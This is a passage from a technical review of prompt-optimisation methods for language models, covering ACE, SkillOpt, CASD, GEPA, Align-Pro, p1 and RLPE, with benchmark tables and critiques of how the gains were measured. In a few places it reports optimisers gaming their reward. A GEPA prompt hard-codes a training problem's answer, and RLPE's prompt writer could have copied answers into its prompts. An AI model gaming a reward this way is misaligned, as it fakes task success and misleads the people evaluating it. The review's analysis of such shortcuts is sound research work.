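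Across 19 combinations of memory system, model and benchmark, this procedure averaged 66.9, compared with 55.5 for full playbooks and 54.1 for no playbook. Most of the improvement came from the final test, since choosing the best full playbook, or none, on practice tasks averaged 66.4 without removing any blocks. Removing individual blocks helped more after ACE's playbooks had grown for longer, adding about three points.

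Accuracy can collapse if a playbook keeps growing and nothing removes old entries. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) tracked an ACE agent whose curator could only add lessons. After 1,000 steps on FiNER, the playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Validation accuracy had peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps, then fell to 6.85%, largely because the agent often failed to give a usable final answer. By contrast, when ACE pruned its playbook, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference on FiNER between limits of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), however, reports that ACE's released code does not prune entries effectively, and for that reason the paper's experiments capped the playbook at 100 entries.

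Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberately harmful reflections. FiNER accuracy fell to 66.7% when the reflections were harmful at every step, but was 76.1% when they were harmful at every fifth step, well above the 70.7% with no playbook. These results look more reassuring than Pham and colleagues', perhaps because the damage depends on how often a bad lesson applies. The bad rule in AppWorld governed the step that ends every task, while a mistaken note about one financial category affects few questions.

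A correct lesson can also do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong task. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model attributed 52% of the failures to following a lesson. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases and valid but unsuited to the task in 41. *RIZZ* (2026) addresses this by keeping separate playbooks for different families of tasks.

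Lee and colleagues instead link each lesson to the attempt it came from, so that the agent can check it before acting. On tasks the agent usually solved without memory, this reduced the failure rate from 6.5% to 4.5%. When they reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of those tasks, so many failures that appear after adding memory are ordinary variation between runs.

### SkillOpt limits and tests its edits

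SkillOpt guards against harmful lessons by testing each update before accepting it. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, improve a single document of instructions, called a skill, for a frozen agent. By default, one step works as follows:

1. The agent attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill.
2. The prompt writer reads successes and failures separately, in groups of up to eight, and proposes text to add, delete or replace.
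3. It merges the proposals, filters out contradictions and advice that fits only one example, and ranks the rest.
4. It applies at most four edits, a limit that falls to two as the search goes on.
5. The software keeps the new skill only if it scores strictly higher on validation tasks.

The prompt writer also receives a record of recently rejected edits so that it doesn't repeat them. After each full pass over the training tasks, it compares how the agent performed on the same tasks with the old and new skills, and writes longer-term guidance.

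SkillOpt came first or tied for first in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and software environment that Yang and colleagues tested. It raised GPT-5.5's average score on six benchmarks in ordinary chat from 58.8% to 82.3%. The final skills were only 300 to 2,000 tokens long. Some also worked in a new environment. For example, a spreadsheet skill learned in OpenAI's Codex raised GPT-5.5's score in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%.

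The benefit of limiting the number of edits is less clear. Removing a limit of four lowered a maths score from 61.3% to 57.3%, but another experiment with that limit scored 56.5%, and limits of eight and 16 did better. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) keeps the validation test but drops much of the rest of the method, arguing that limits on update size become counterproductive as models improve.

### One pass over stored attempts

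Coding-Agent Skill Distillation (CASD) removes the search loop. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, a file of past attempts and a one-paragraph request to write a better prompt. The agent decides how to analyse the file. It typically writes programs that count failures and repeated actions, then reads the attempts that look most informative. It then writes the new prompt but never tests it.

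Counting across all the stored attempts can reveal problems that no single attempt makes obvious. In a simulated telecoms help desk, one customer had no service because of both a phone setting and an unpaid bill. CASD's analysis showed that the target model had never taken a payment in any of the 50 stored attempts, so the prompt CASD produced included a rule about billing. GEPA and SkillOpt, which read small batches, produced prompts without such a rule, and the target model failed the task when using them.

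The target model was GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. In the columns marked "same data", all three methods had the same training tasks, although GEPA and SkillOpt could run new attempts on them. In the last two columns, GEPA and SkillOpt also had separate validation tasks.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | CASD | GEPA, same data | SkillOpt, same data | GEPA, extra data | SkillOpt, extra data |
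|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 56.7% | **83.3%** | 74.0% | 68.0% | not run | not run |
| Retail help desk | 32.5% | 40.0% | 39.2% | 38.3% | **46.7%** | 38.3% |
| Telecoms help desk | 19.2% | 39.2% | 17.5% | 25.8% | 15.8% | **44.2%** |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3% | 51.3% | **60.7%** | 38.7% | 56.7% | 48.0% |

With the same data, CASD gained 16.6 points on average, GEPA 10.9 and SkillOpt 5.3. According to the abstract, CASD stayed ahead on two of the four benchmarks when its rivals had extra data, but it scored highest only on ALFWorld, where nobody ran the extra-data version, and came second on the other three.

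The ranking is uncertain for several reasons. Each test had only 40 or 50 tasks, and Singh and colleagues estimate a standard error of about seven points for a single run. They gave GEPA 120 evaluations, far fewer than in its original tests, although doubling that number on the telecoms task produced an identical prompt. GEPA also gained about twice as much as SkillOpt with the same data, whereas Yang and colleagues had found SkillOpt better in every comparison.

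CASD's cost advantage is easier to establish, at least over SkillOpt. Four prompts cost $6.40 with CASD, $8.40 with GEPA and $142.50 with SkillOpt. CASD's figure excludes the cost of collecting the stored attempts, which a developer may already have from normal use.

CASD's prompts also replaced some of the target model's reasoning. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini scored 83.3% with the optimised prompt and no reasoning, compared with 71.3% with reasoning and no optimised prompt, while writing about a fifth as many tokens. Reasoning still did better on telecoms and spreadsheets, by about six and ten points respectively. Singh and colleagues suggest that a prompt can store general policies but can't replace the reasoning needed to work out what is particular to a new task.

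*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the testing but lets an agent manage it. The agent decides which prompts to test and when to go back to an earlier one, and keeps its own file of lessons about the search. With the same number of calls to the target model, it scored between one and two points higher than GEPA on three benchmarks and 11 points higher on Terminal-Bench, a set of software tasks.

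### Paying for the lessons on every call

On AppWorld, an agent using ACE's playbook read about 366,000 input tokens per task, compared with 169,000 for one using GEPA's prompt. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. In Zhang and colleagues' test with GPT-5.1, 92% of ACE's input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 83%. A shorter prompt would also benefit from caching, so caching reduces ACE's extra cost but doesn't eliminate it.

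A version of ACE that went through the training tasks once took 39 million input tokens to build, compared with GEPA's 204 million, mainly because ACE did not test candidate prompts on validation tasks. Pham and colleagues found such tests most useful for avoiding harmful playbooks.

Cai and colleagues estimate that Training-Free GRPO with DeepSeek costs about $0.02 per maths problem, compared with $0.005 for ReTool on continuously busy hardware. At those prices, ReTool's $10,000 training would pay for itself after about 665,000 problems. For a service with little traffic, DeepSeek could stay cheaper because the developer wouldn't have to rent idle processors.

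Lessons may also preserve details of the training problems. Cai and colleagues told the model to write general strategies, but one of its 48 lessons is that southwest and southeast form a right angle, and another is a procedure for a particular kind of prime-number question. Such entries take up space in every prompt but help with few problems. Other lessons can become outdated, for example when an app changes its interface. Zhang and colleagues point out that the entries are readable, so a developer can find and delete them.

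## Training a second model to write the prompts: Align-Pro and p1

In GEPA, ACE and the other methods described so far, the prompt writer's weights stay fixed, as do the target model's, so the prompt writer doesn't get better at its job from one search to the next. Another design trains the prompt writer with reinforcement learning. The prompt writer produces a prompt, the target model attempts the task with it, and the training algorithm uses the reward to update the prompt writer's weights. The target model's weights don't change, whereas Tiwari and colleagues tested training them jointly with the prompts. A developer can therefore train a small open model to write prompts for a large closed one.

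### From gibberish to readable prompts

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, inserted a small layer into distilGPT-2, a small language model, and trained only that layer. The modified model generated prompts of two or five tokens for another model, RoBERTa-large, which used them to classify short texts. A prompt may get a high reward because the input is easy, not because the prompt is good. To correct for this, Deng and colleagues scored each prompt relative to others tried on the same input, using the formula that GRPO later used to compare answers.

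The prompts improved classification even though many were ungrammatical gibberish, and they kept much of their effect when used with other models.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *StablePrompt*, used a whole language model as the prompt writer, which led to readable instructions. They trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). To guard against drift, the software saves a copy of the prompt writer, called the anchor, and regularly compares it with the current version. The current version becomes the new anchor if it is clearly better, and training goes back to the anchor if it is clearly worse. Between these checks, a penalty keeps the prompt writer close to the anchor.

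With Google's Gemma 7B as both prompt writer and target model, StablePrompt averaged 76.4% on six classification tasks. APE averaged 70.1%, hand-written prompts 65.2%, and fine-tuning on a few examples 59.3%. StablePrompt's figure is too high because Kwon and colleagues ran the five prompts with the highest rewards on the test set and reported the best score. The experiment also doesn't show that training the prompt writer caused the gain, since sampling many prompts from an untrained writer and keeping the best might work as well. *PRL* (2025) kept the general design but trained the prompt writer with GRPO.

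### Align-Pro's objective

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, studied mathematically how close a prompted frozen model can come to a fine-tuned one. Their prompt writer rewrites each user's request instead of producing one system prompt. Given a request $x$, it produces the rewrite $x'$ with probability $\rho(x' \mid x)$, and the target model $\pi_F$ answers the rewrite. The probability of an answer $y$ is therefore

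$$\tilde{\pi}_\rho(y \mid x) = \sum_{x'} \rho(x' \mid x)\, \pi_F(y \mid x').$$

Training looks for the prompt writer that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \rho(\cdot \mid x),\; y \sim \pi_F(\cdot \mid x')}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\rho_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ scores the answer against the user's original request. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the rewrite probabilities have moved from those of the starting prompt writer, $\rho_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for moving.

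If $R(x,x')$ is the average reward for answers to the rewrite $x'$, the optimal prompt writer is

$$\rho^*(x' \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho_0(x' \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,x')}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that $\rho_0$ chooses equally between two rewrites, whose average rewards are 0.8 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the optimal prompt writer picks the better one 57% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it does so 95% of the time. A rewrite that $\rho_0$ would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

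### The bound on the gap with fine-tuning

The standard of comparison is $\pi^*$, the best model that fine-tuning could produce with the same reward and a KL penalty of its own. If $J$ is the average reward without any penalty, Trivedi and colleagues prove that $J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde{\pi}_{\rho^*})$ is at most

$$\underbrace{r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{TV}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid x), \pi_F(\cdot \mid x))\big]}_{\text{tuning distance}} + \underbrace{r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{TV}(\pi_F(\cdot \mid x), \pi_F(\cdot \mid x'))\big]}_{\text{rewriting distance}} - \underbrace{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_0)\big]}_{\text{training credit}}.$$

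Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and the rewrites $x'$ in the rewriting distance come from the untrained prompt writer. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is 0 if two models give every answer with the same probability, and 1 if they never give the same answer. The proof goes from the fine-tuned model to the prompted one in three steps:

- Replace the fine-tuned model with the frozen one, still using the user's own words. The loss of reward is at most the tuning distance.
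- Add the untrained prompt writer. Its rewrites change the frozen model's answers, which costs at most the rewriting distance.
- Train the prompt writer. The optimal one does at least as well as the untrained one even after paying its KL penalty, so it must gain at least the amount of that penalty, the training credit.

With the usual definition of total variation, the argument assumes that rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$. It also assumes that the same reward is the right measure for both models and that training finds the exact optimum. In their experiments, Trivedi and colleagues used PPO, which only approximates that optimum.

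The bound limits how large the shortfall can be, but it doesn't show that a frozen model must fall short. That would require a lower bound, which Trivedi and colleagues leave to future work. The existing bound also doesn't guarantee that the shortfall is small. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway, so a tuning distance of 0.7, a rewriting distance of 0.5 and a training credit of 0.05 would give a limit of 1.15, which excludes no possible shortfall. Large distances are likely with long answers, because small differences at each token add up.

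Trivedi and colleagues also suggest that moving the prompt writer a limited distance from its starting point can match fine-tuning. The theorem doesn't support this, because the training credit never exceeds the reward that training adds. In the example with two rewrites, setting $\lambda = 0.1$ raises the average reward by 0.14, but the training credit is 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the reward rises by 0.15 and the credit falls to 0.007. The bound can therefore get looser as the prompt writer gets better.

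In the experiments, small models from Microsoft and Alibaba rewrote requests for two target models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the target models' answers to the original requests. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, Align-Pro won an average of 58 comparisons out of 100 and lost 29. This shows that the rewrites helped, but not whether training the prompt writer improved them, because Trivedi and colleagues report no results for the untrained prompt writer.

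The comparison may also have been unfair. One printed answer from the set-up without a prompt writer begins by offering a "refined version of the text" for another language model, which suggests the target model received the rewriting instruction along with the question.

### Advice for each question

A prompt writer that sees each question can adapt the prompt to it, but it must run on every call. It can also solve the question itself and put the answer in the prompt. *GPS* (2025) treats this as a failure, because the prompt writer learns to answer questions instead of learning to write prompts, and uses a training method that discourages putting answers in the prompt.

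In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report larger gains from this design on tasks that need specialised knowledge. They trained small Qwen models with GRPO to advise closed models. In their tax test, the target model calculates what a person owes, the adviser comments, and the target model revises its answer. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone and 52.0% with an untrained adviser. GEPA raised the advised system's score to 58.4%, while training the adviser raised it to 76.8% with the same number of calls to the reward function.

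The same adviser raised the newer GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6% without further training. The transfer was weaker in translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. There, the adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8, probably because GPT-5 could already do most of what the advice helped with. The tests were small, with 25 tax problems and 50 translations.

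The reward needs to come from the target model's results. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes using GRPO to train an adviser to match a teacher model's advice. The reward rose on the training questions, but the target model's answers didn't improve.

### Why the reward can be too noisy to learn from

*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returned to the search for one reusable system prompt. Its prompt writer receives a short, fixed request for a system prompt and never sees the target model's transcripts. At each step, the prompt writer produces 16 system prompts, and the target model answers the training questions with each one. A variant of GRPO then makes the higher-scoring prompts more likely.

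Gao and colleagues first used Qwen3-4B-Instruct in both roles. Training steadily raised the reward on examples for IFBench, a test of obeying exact constraints, but hardly changed it on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 maths competition. To explain the difference, they split the variation in the prompts' scores into two parts.

Suppose that there is one question, and that system prompt $n$ leads to a correct answer with probability $q_n$. The target model answers $M$ times with each of $N$ system prompts, and each prompt's score is its share of correct answers. The expected variance of these scores is

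$$\underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{q_n(1-q_n)}{M}}_{\text{between responses}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(q_n-\bar{q})^2}_{\text{between system prompts}},$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average of the $q_n$. The variation between responses is noise from sampling. The variation between system prompts is the signal, because it reflects real differences in quality. With $K$ questions, each $q_n$ becomes an average over the questions, and the noise shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/(KM)$.

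In this invented example, system prompts A and B succeed 60% and 40% of the time on the first question.

| Training questions | Answers per question | Between responses (noise) | Between system prompts (signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| One | 16 | 0.0075 | 0.01 |
| Two, with A ahead by 60% to 40% on both | 16 | 0.00375 | 0.01 |
| Two, with B ahead by 60% to 40% on the second | 16 | 0.00375 | 0 |

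With one answer each, the noise is 12 times the signal. Prompt A outscores prompt B only 36% of the time, B outscores A 16% of the time, and otherwise they tie. An update based on these scores would often reward the wrong prompt or give the model nothing to learn from. With 16 answers each, the signal exceeds the noise. Adding a question helps if A is better on that question too. If B is better on it by the same amount, the prompts' average scores are equal, and more answers won't separate them.

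Gao and colleagues measured both quantities using 16 system prompts and 128 answers to each question. On AIME, the noise was larger than the signal, and adding questions lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. On IFBench, the signal was larger than the noise, and adding questions barely changed the ratio. They conclude that prompts that help with one IFBench example tend to help with others. This is true only in comparison with AIME, because the ratio would rise with each added question if the same prompts were always best.

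### Training on two questions

The p1 method trains its prompt writer on only the two questions that best separate good system prompts from bad ones. To find them, it takes 16 system prompts from the untrained prompt writer and tries each one many times on every question. For each possible pair of questions, it calculates the variance of the prompts' scores and subtracts the estimated noise, then chooses the pair with the highest remaining variance.

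Training on fewer questions doesn't necessarily require fewer answers. Measuring AIME with 128 answers per question, as in the analysis, takes 61,440 answers before training starts. Each training step then uses 512 more, about as many as a step on all 30 questions with one answer each.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. HMMT is another US maths competition.

| Method | Training questions | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, Nov 2025 | HMMT, Feb 2026 |
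|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | | 47.0% | 54.4% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| GEPA | 15, plus 15 for validation | 46.9% | 54.2% | 40.6% | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | All 30 | 47.2% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 27.0% |
| p1, pair 1 and 23 | 2 | **54.0%** | **62.2%** | **45.4%** | **29.4%** |
| p1, pair 17 and 27 | 2 | 50.1% | 57.2% | 42.3% | 28.3% |
| p1, question 25 only | 1 | 45.0% | 51.3% | 38.6% | 26.1% |

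The best pair improved accuracy on all four tests, so the gain isn't limited to one competition. GEPA scored 46.7% on AIME 2025 when trained on the same pair, so the choice of questions alone doesn't explain p1's lead. Although the selection procedure ranked both pairs near the top, one produced more than twice the gain of the other. Training on a single question raised the training reward but often lowered the test scores.

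On IFBench, training on selected questions made the results worse. The score was 35.0% without optimisation, 39.1% with GEPA and 39.5% with reinforcement learning on all 64 training questions. The reinforcement learning score fell to 37.4% with 16 selected questions, 35.7% with four and 35.4% with one, even though the training reward improved more with each smaller set. The full set already had a usable signal, so removing questions mainly increased overfitting.

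In the maths searches, the best p1 prompt tells the target model to write out its raw thoughts at length, including doubts, dead ends and backtracking. GEPA's prompt contains a worked solution to one of the training problems and ends by giving that problem's answer, 23, as the required final answer. GEPA's instruction to record specialised facts may have encouraged this.

The p1 prompt seems to have produced a general habit, like those Melcer and colleagues found in their prompts, rather than new mathematical knowledge. That would fit the small gain for Qwen3-1.7B, which ran in a mode where it already reasoned at length before answering. Its best pair of questions raised AIME 2025 accuracy only from 35.6% to 37.0%. Gao and colleagues' analysis covers only right-or-wrong rewards, and they don't know in general when two questions can stand in for a whole task.

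### RLPE trains the prompt writer to read transcripts

Reinforcement Learned Prompt Engineering (*RLPE*; Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) gives the prompt writer the information that p1 leaves out. The prompt writer sees ten of the target model's attempts, each with the question, reasoning, answer, verdict and correct answer, and writes one prompt for the whole benchmark. Its reward is the target model's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt. After training, the prompt writer runs once per task, and the target model then works without it.

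Singhal and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B separately on three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH, difficult reasoning problems) and PlanBench (planning how to restack blocks). The target model was OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort. Like p1, RLPE filters its training questions, keeping those that the target model answered correctly more often with known good prompts than with known weak ones.

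Each training run generated 12,800 prompts. Testing each prompt once on its ten questions would take about 128,000 runs of the target model. Training took 9 to 14 hours on five B200 GPUs.

The prompt writer saw the correct answers to the questions that determined its reward, so it could have scored well by copying them into the prompt. It was told to write a prompt that would work across the benchmark, but the reward didn't enforce this. The results on separate test questions show that it also learned something more general.

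In the next table, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrote prompts from the same kind of transcripts without training. Their scores and RLPE's are averages over ten prompts. GEPA and TextGrad each used GPT-5.6 Sol to write prompts and chose the best one on a validation set. None of the RLPE models trained on JustLogic, a test of deductive reasoning.

| Prompt writer | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench | JustLogic |
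|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, RLPE | **51.6%** | **27.5%** | 46.6% | 53.0–54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | **58.1%** | 55.4% |
| GEPA | below RLPE | below RLPE | 50.8% | **65.5%** |
| TextGrad | below RLPE | below RLPE | 51.5% | 58.4% |

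The comparison with the untrained Qwen model is good evidence that training the prompt writer worked, because the two differ only in their weights. Some of the gain probably came from making the target model reason more. Singhal and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks on which higher reasoning effort raised accuracy a lot, and one RLPE prompt for BBEH forbids guessing and requires every intermediate step. A developer might get part of the benefit by raising the target model's reasoning effort setting.

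The PlanBench result depends on a change in scoring. The original task accepted valid plans of any length, so GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 often wrote prompts instructing the target model to put every block on the table and rebuild from there. After training, Singhal and colleagues switched to a version that accepts only the shortest plans. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 23.0 points and RLPE's by 15.9, which moved RLPE from about four points behind to three points ahead. Singhal and colleagues consider the new version fairer because its instructions specify short plans, but RLPE had been trained on the original task.

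The skill transferred only partly to new tasks. On JustLogic, the three trained prompt writers beat the untrained one by 3 to 4.4 points, whichever task they had trained on. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the trained writers without any training. GEPA, which searched for prompts on JustLogic directly, gained 17 points over the baseline. A trained prompt writer that makes one attempt at an unfamiliar task therefore does much worse than a full search.

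It also transferred unevenly to new target models. Given transcripts from five other models, the prompt writer trained on Enigmata wrote new prompts for them. It raised the average score of the larger gpt-oss-120b by 12.3 points and GPT-5 nano's by 1.2, but lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B by between 1.7 and 3.4 points. Part of what it learned seems to be about the weaknesses of the gpt-oss models.

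Training also made RLPE better at revising prompts, a skill the reward never targeted directly. When Singhal and colleagues asked each model to revise the untrained Qwen model's prompts, RLPE's revisions raised Enigmata scores by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two models' gains on BBEH were nearly equal. RLPE gained little from revising its own prompts, with an improvement of less than three points on any benchmark.

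## Tests of whether the gains are real

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, often with a single search per task. Such tests can overstate a method's benefits, because the search may have been lucky or the seed prompt so poor that almost any revision would have helped. Several teams examined this problem in 2026, although some were also promoting rival methods.

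### How often a search beats the original prompt

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) compared six methods, including APE, OPRO and one of their own, on four tasks. Each search used 20 training questions and tried about 100 prompts, and they scored the chosen prompt on 100 other questions. They ran each method three times on each task with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model, for a total of 72 runs. In 49% of the runs, the chosen prompt scored lower than the unoptimised one.

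This doesn't mean that half the prompts did real harm. If optimisation made no difference at all, random variation would still put about half the scores below the original. The figure also combines one task on which the searches worked with three on which they didn't:

| Task | Unoptimised prompt | Average of the six methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 72.8 | **74.8** |
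| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.2 | **83.5** |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.1 | **69.6** |
| XSum | 76.0 | 75.8 | **76.6** |

All six methods improved the average score on HelpSteer2. If every run on that task succeeded, 65% of the runs on the other three tasks scored below the original prompt.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a pattern they call "can but doesn't". HelpSteer2 requires the model to apply a rubric and report the result in JSON, a structured data format. Haiku could do this but wrote ordinary prose unless prompted otherwise, so the searches could improve its results by finding the missing instruction. The other tasks accept prose, which Haiku already wrote well. The pattern depends on the model as well as the task. On Feedback-Bench, four methods helped Amazon's Nova Lite, but only one helped Haiku. On HelpSteer2, only one method helped Nova Lite.

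The team turned this into a headroom test, meant to show whether a search is worth paying for. A developer writes 10 to 20 prompts, scores them on 20 held-out questions, and runs the search only if the best one beats the original prompt by more than two points. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about $5. A two-point threshold separates HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but so would any threshold between 1.1 and 6.8 points. The researchers derived the two-point threshold from those same four tasks, so its accuracy on new tasks is unknown.

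The experiment is also weak evidence about GEPA, which was not among the six methods tested. It used only twenty training questions, and a larger set might have produced better prompts. Zhang and colleagues reply that most developers have no more than twenty labelled examples, so a method that needs hundreds is impractical for them.

In a second experiment, on systems with two modules, the team wrote ten prompts for each module and tried all 100 pairs on 30 questions, for three tasks and two models. They found no significant sign that the best prompt for one module depended on the prompt for the other, which supports improving modules one at a time, as GEPA does. The test could have missed small effects, since the best pair beat the pair formed by choosing each module's prompt separately by up to 3.3 points. Question difficulty explained between 19% and 91% of the variation in scores, while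 each module's prompt explained less than 1%.

### A simple control for GEPA

In November 2026, Chen tested how much GEPA's transcripts and Pareto rule contribute by comparing GEPA with a control, similar to APE, that leaves them out. The control shows the prompt writer a few random training examples, asks for a new prompt, scores it on 15 to 50 validation questions and keeps it if it is the best so far.

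| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 Mini, control | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA | Qwen3-8B, control | Qwen3-8B, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.00 | **65.00** | 61.33 | **63.33** |
| LiveBench-Math | 59.52 | **64.21** | 65.08 | **70.57** |
| AIME-2025 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 55.33 | **59.33** |
| HoVer | **54.67** | 49.67 | **56.67** | 53.33 |
| IFBench | **51.53** | 49.83 | **43.88** | 40.65 |
| PUPA | **94.09** | 90.10 | **90.02** | 87.57 |
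| Average | 61.14 | 61.14 | 62.05 | **62.46** |

On GPT-4.1 Mini, the control matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer rollouts and at about two-thirds of the cost. GEPA still scored higher than the control on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math with both models, and on AIME-2025 with Qwen3-8B.

The control's tie with GEPA depends on a longer search for HoVer. The control first scored 45.67 there with 620 rollouts, so Chen replaced that result with one from 7,068 rollouts, slightly more than GEPA used. With the shorter run, the control would have averaged 59.64, about 1.5 points below GEPA, with only about a sixth as many rollouts overall.

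Chen also gave the control more rollouts on two benchmarks where GEPA led. On HotpotQA, this raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score to 63.67 but didn't improve Qwen3-8B's. On LiveBench-Math, it raised the validation scores but lowered the test scores. GEPA's written feedback may be what helps on these tasks, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of GEPA's other features.

Chen applied the same approach to StablePrompt, which trains its prompt writer, by freezing the prompt writer and keeping the rest of the method. Accuracy on six classification tasks was 77.1% without training and 76.7% with it. Training did help by 1.8 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 4.4 points on 24 tasks that involve guessing an instruction from examples. The 4.4-point gain disappeared when the frozen version searched for 100 rounds instead of 30.

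*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, August 2026) describes a method that keeps the feedback but drops the pool of candidates. A separate teacher model reads the results of the target model's attempts and repeatedly revises a single prompt. Chang and Chen reported that this matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and that its advantage grew with stronger teacher models. GEPA's Pareto rule may therefore matter less when a capable model writes the prompts. Agrawal and colleagues had tested that rule with Qwen3-8B writing its own prompts. In interactive games, Chang and Chen found their method broadly competitive with GEPA, while GRPO did better on some tasks.

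### Starting scores that don't match

Chen's results also provide a check on the original GEPA experiments, because both papers used the same models and benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | GEPA paper: unoptimised | GEPA paper: GEPA | Chen: unoptimised | Chen: GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 32.00 | 47.33 | 59.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.95 | 65.01 | 70.57 |
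| Qwen3-8B, average of six | 45.23 | 54.85 | 51.08 | 62.46 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 59.33 | 40.00 | 48.00 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, average of six | 53.03 | 65.22 | 50.20 | 61.14 |

Before optimisation, Qwen3-8B's maths scores were 16 to 20 points higher in Chen's experiments than in the other paper, while GPT-4.1 Mini's were lower. Differences in output limits or other settings could have caused this. GEPA's average gains were still similar in the two papers, at 9.6 and 11.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 12.2 and 10.9 for GPT-4.1 Mini. That is good evidence that GEPA improves on these seed prompts. Because baselines can differ this much, comparing one paper's optimised score with another paper's baseline can be badly misleading.

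*ROMA* (2026) gives a third set of results for GPT-4.1 Mini with GEPA, averaged over five runs. The model scored 62.0% on HotpotQA and 30.0% on AIME-2025. The AIME score is about half that in the GEPA paper, but the search used 560 evaluations instead of 1,839, and other settings may also have differed.

### The same search, run again

GEPA makes random choices as it searches, so two runs can end with different prompts. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA three times on most tasks. The standard deviation of the final test scores was 4.0 points on HotpotQA with both GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3-8B, two to three points on HoVer, and about one to two points on IFBench.

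If two equally good methods each had a standard deviation of four points across runs, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ points. GEPA's six-point lead over Chen's control on HotpotQA is about that large, so one run of each can't establish which is better.

The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' main experiment. They tried nine ways of using Merge, GEPA's step for combining two candidates, and at least one of them beat GEPA without Merge on every model and benchmark. But if Merge had no effect and scores had a standard deviation of four points, the best of nine runs would still score about six points above average. The largest improvement they found was 6.3 points. Three of the settings led to falls of more than 20 points, but when the team repeated the failed Qwen3-8B searches, the scores returned to within a few points of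 normal. One failure does seem to recur, since Merge brought Qwen3-8B down to 29.08 on IFBench in Chen's run, close to the 28.23 in the GEPA paper.

Results can vary even more when there is little training data. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) used 30 training and 50 test problems in arithmetic, with GPT-4o-mini as the target model. Singh's own version of GEPA averaged 34.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of seven points. One of Singh's variants averaged 39.3% with three candidates per round and 55.6% with five, but the standard deviation rose from 4.7 to 17.5 points. The five-candidate result comes from only three runs.

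The seed prompt scored 62.4% on the same test and a fixed step-by-step prompt scored 70.0%, so GEPA appears to have made the prompt much worse. Some of that apparent loss would be an artefact if Singh scored prompts differently during the searches and in the fixed-prompt tests. There is reason to suspect this because the seed prompt scored only about 33% on the training problems, and a 29-point gap is too large to be chance. The step-by-step prompt is still a useful comparison, since it required no search.

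### Luck on small validation sets

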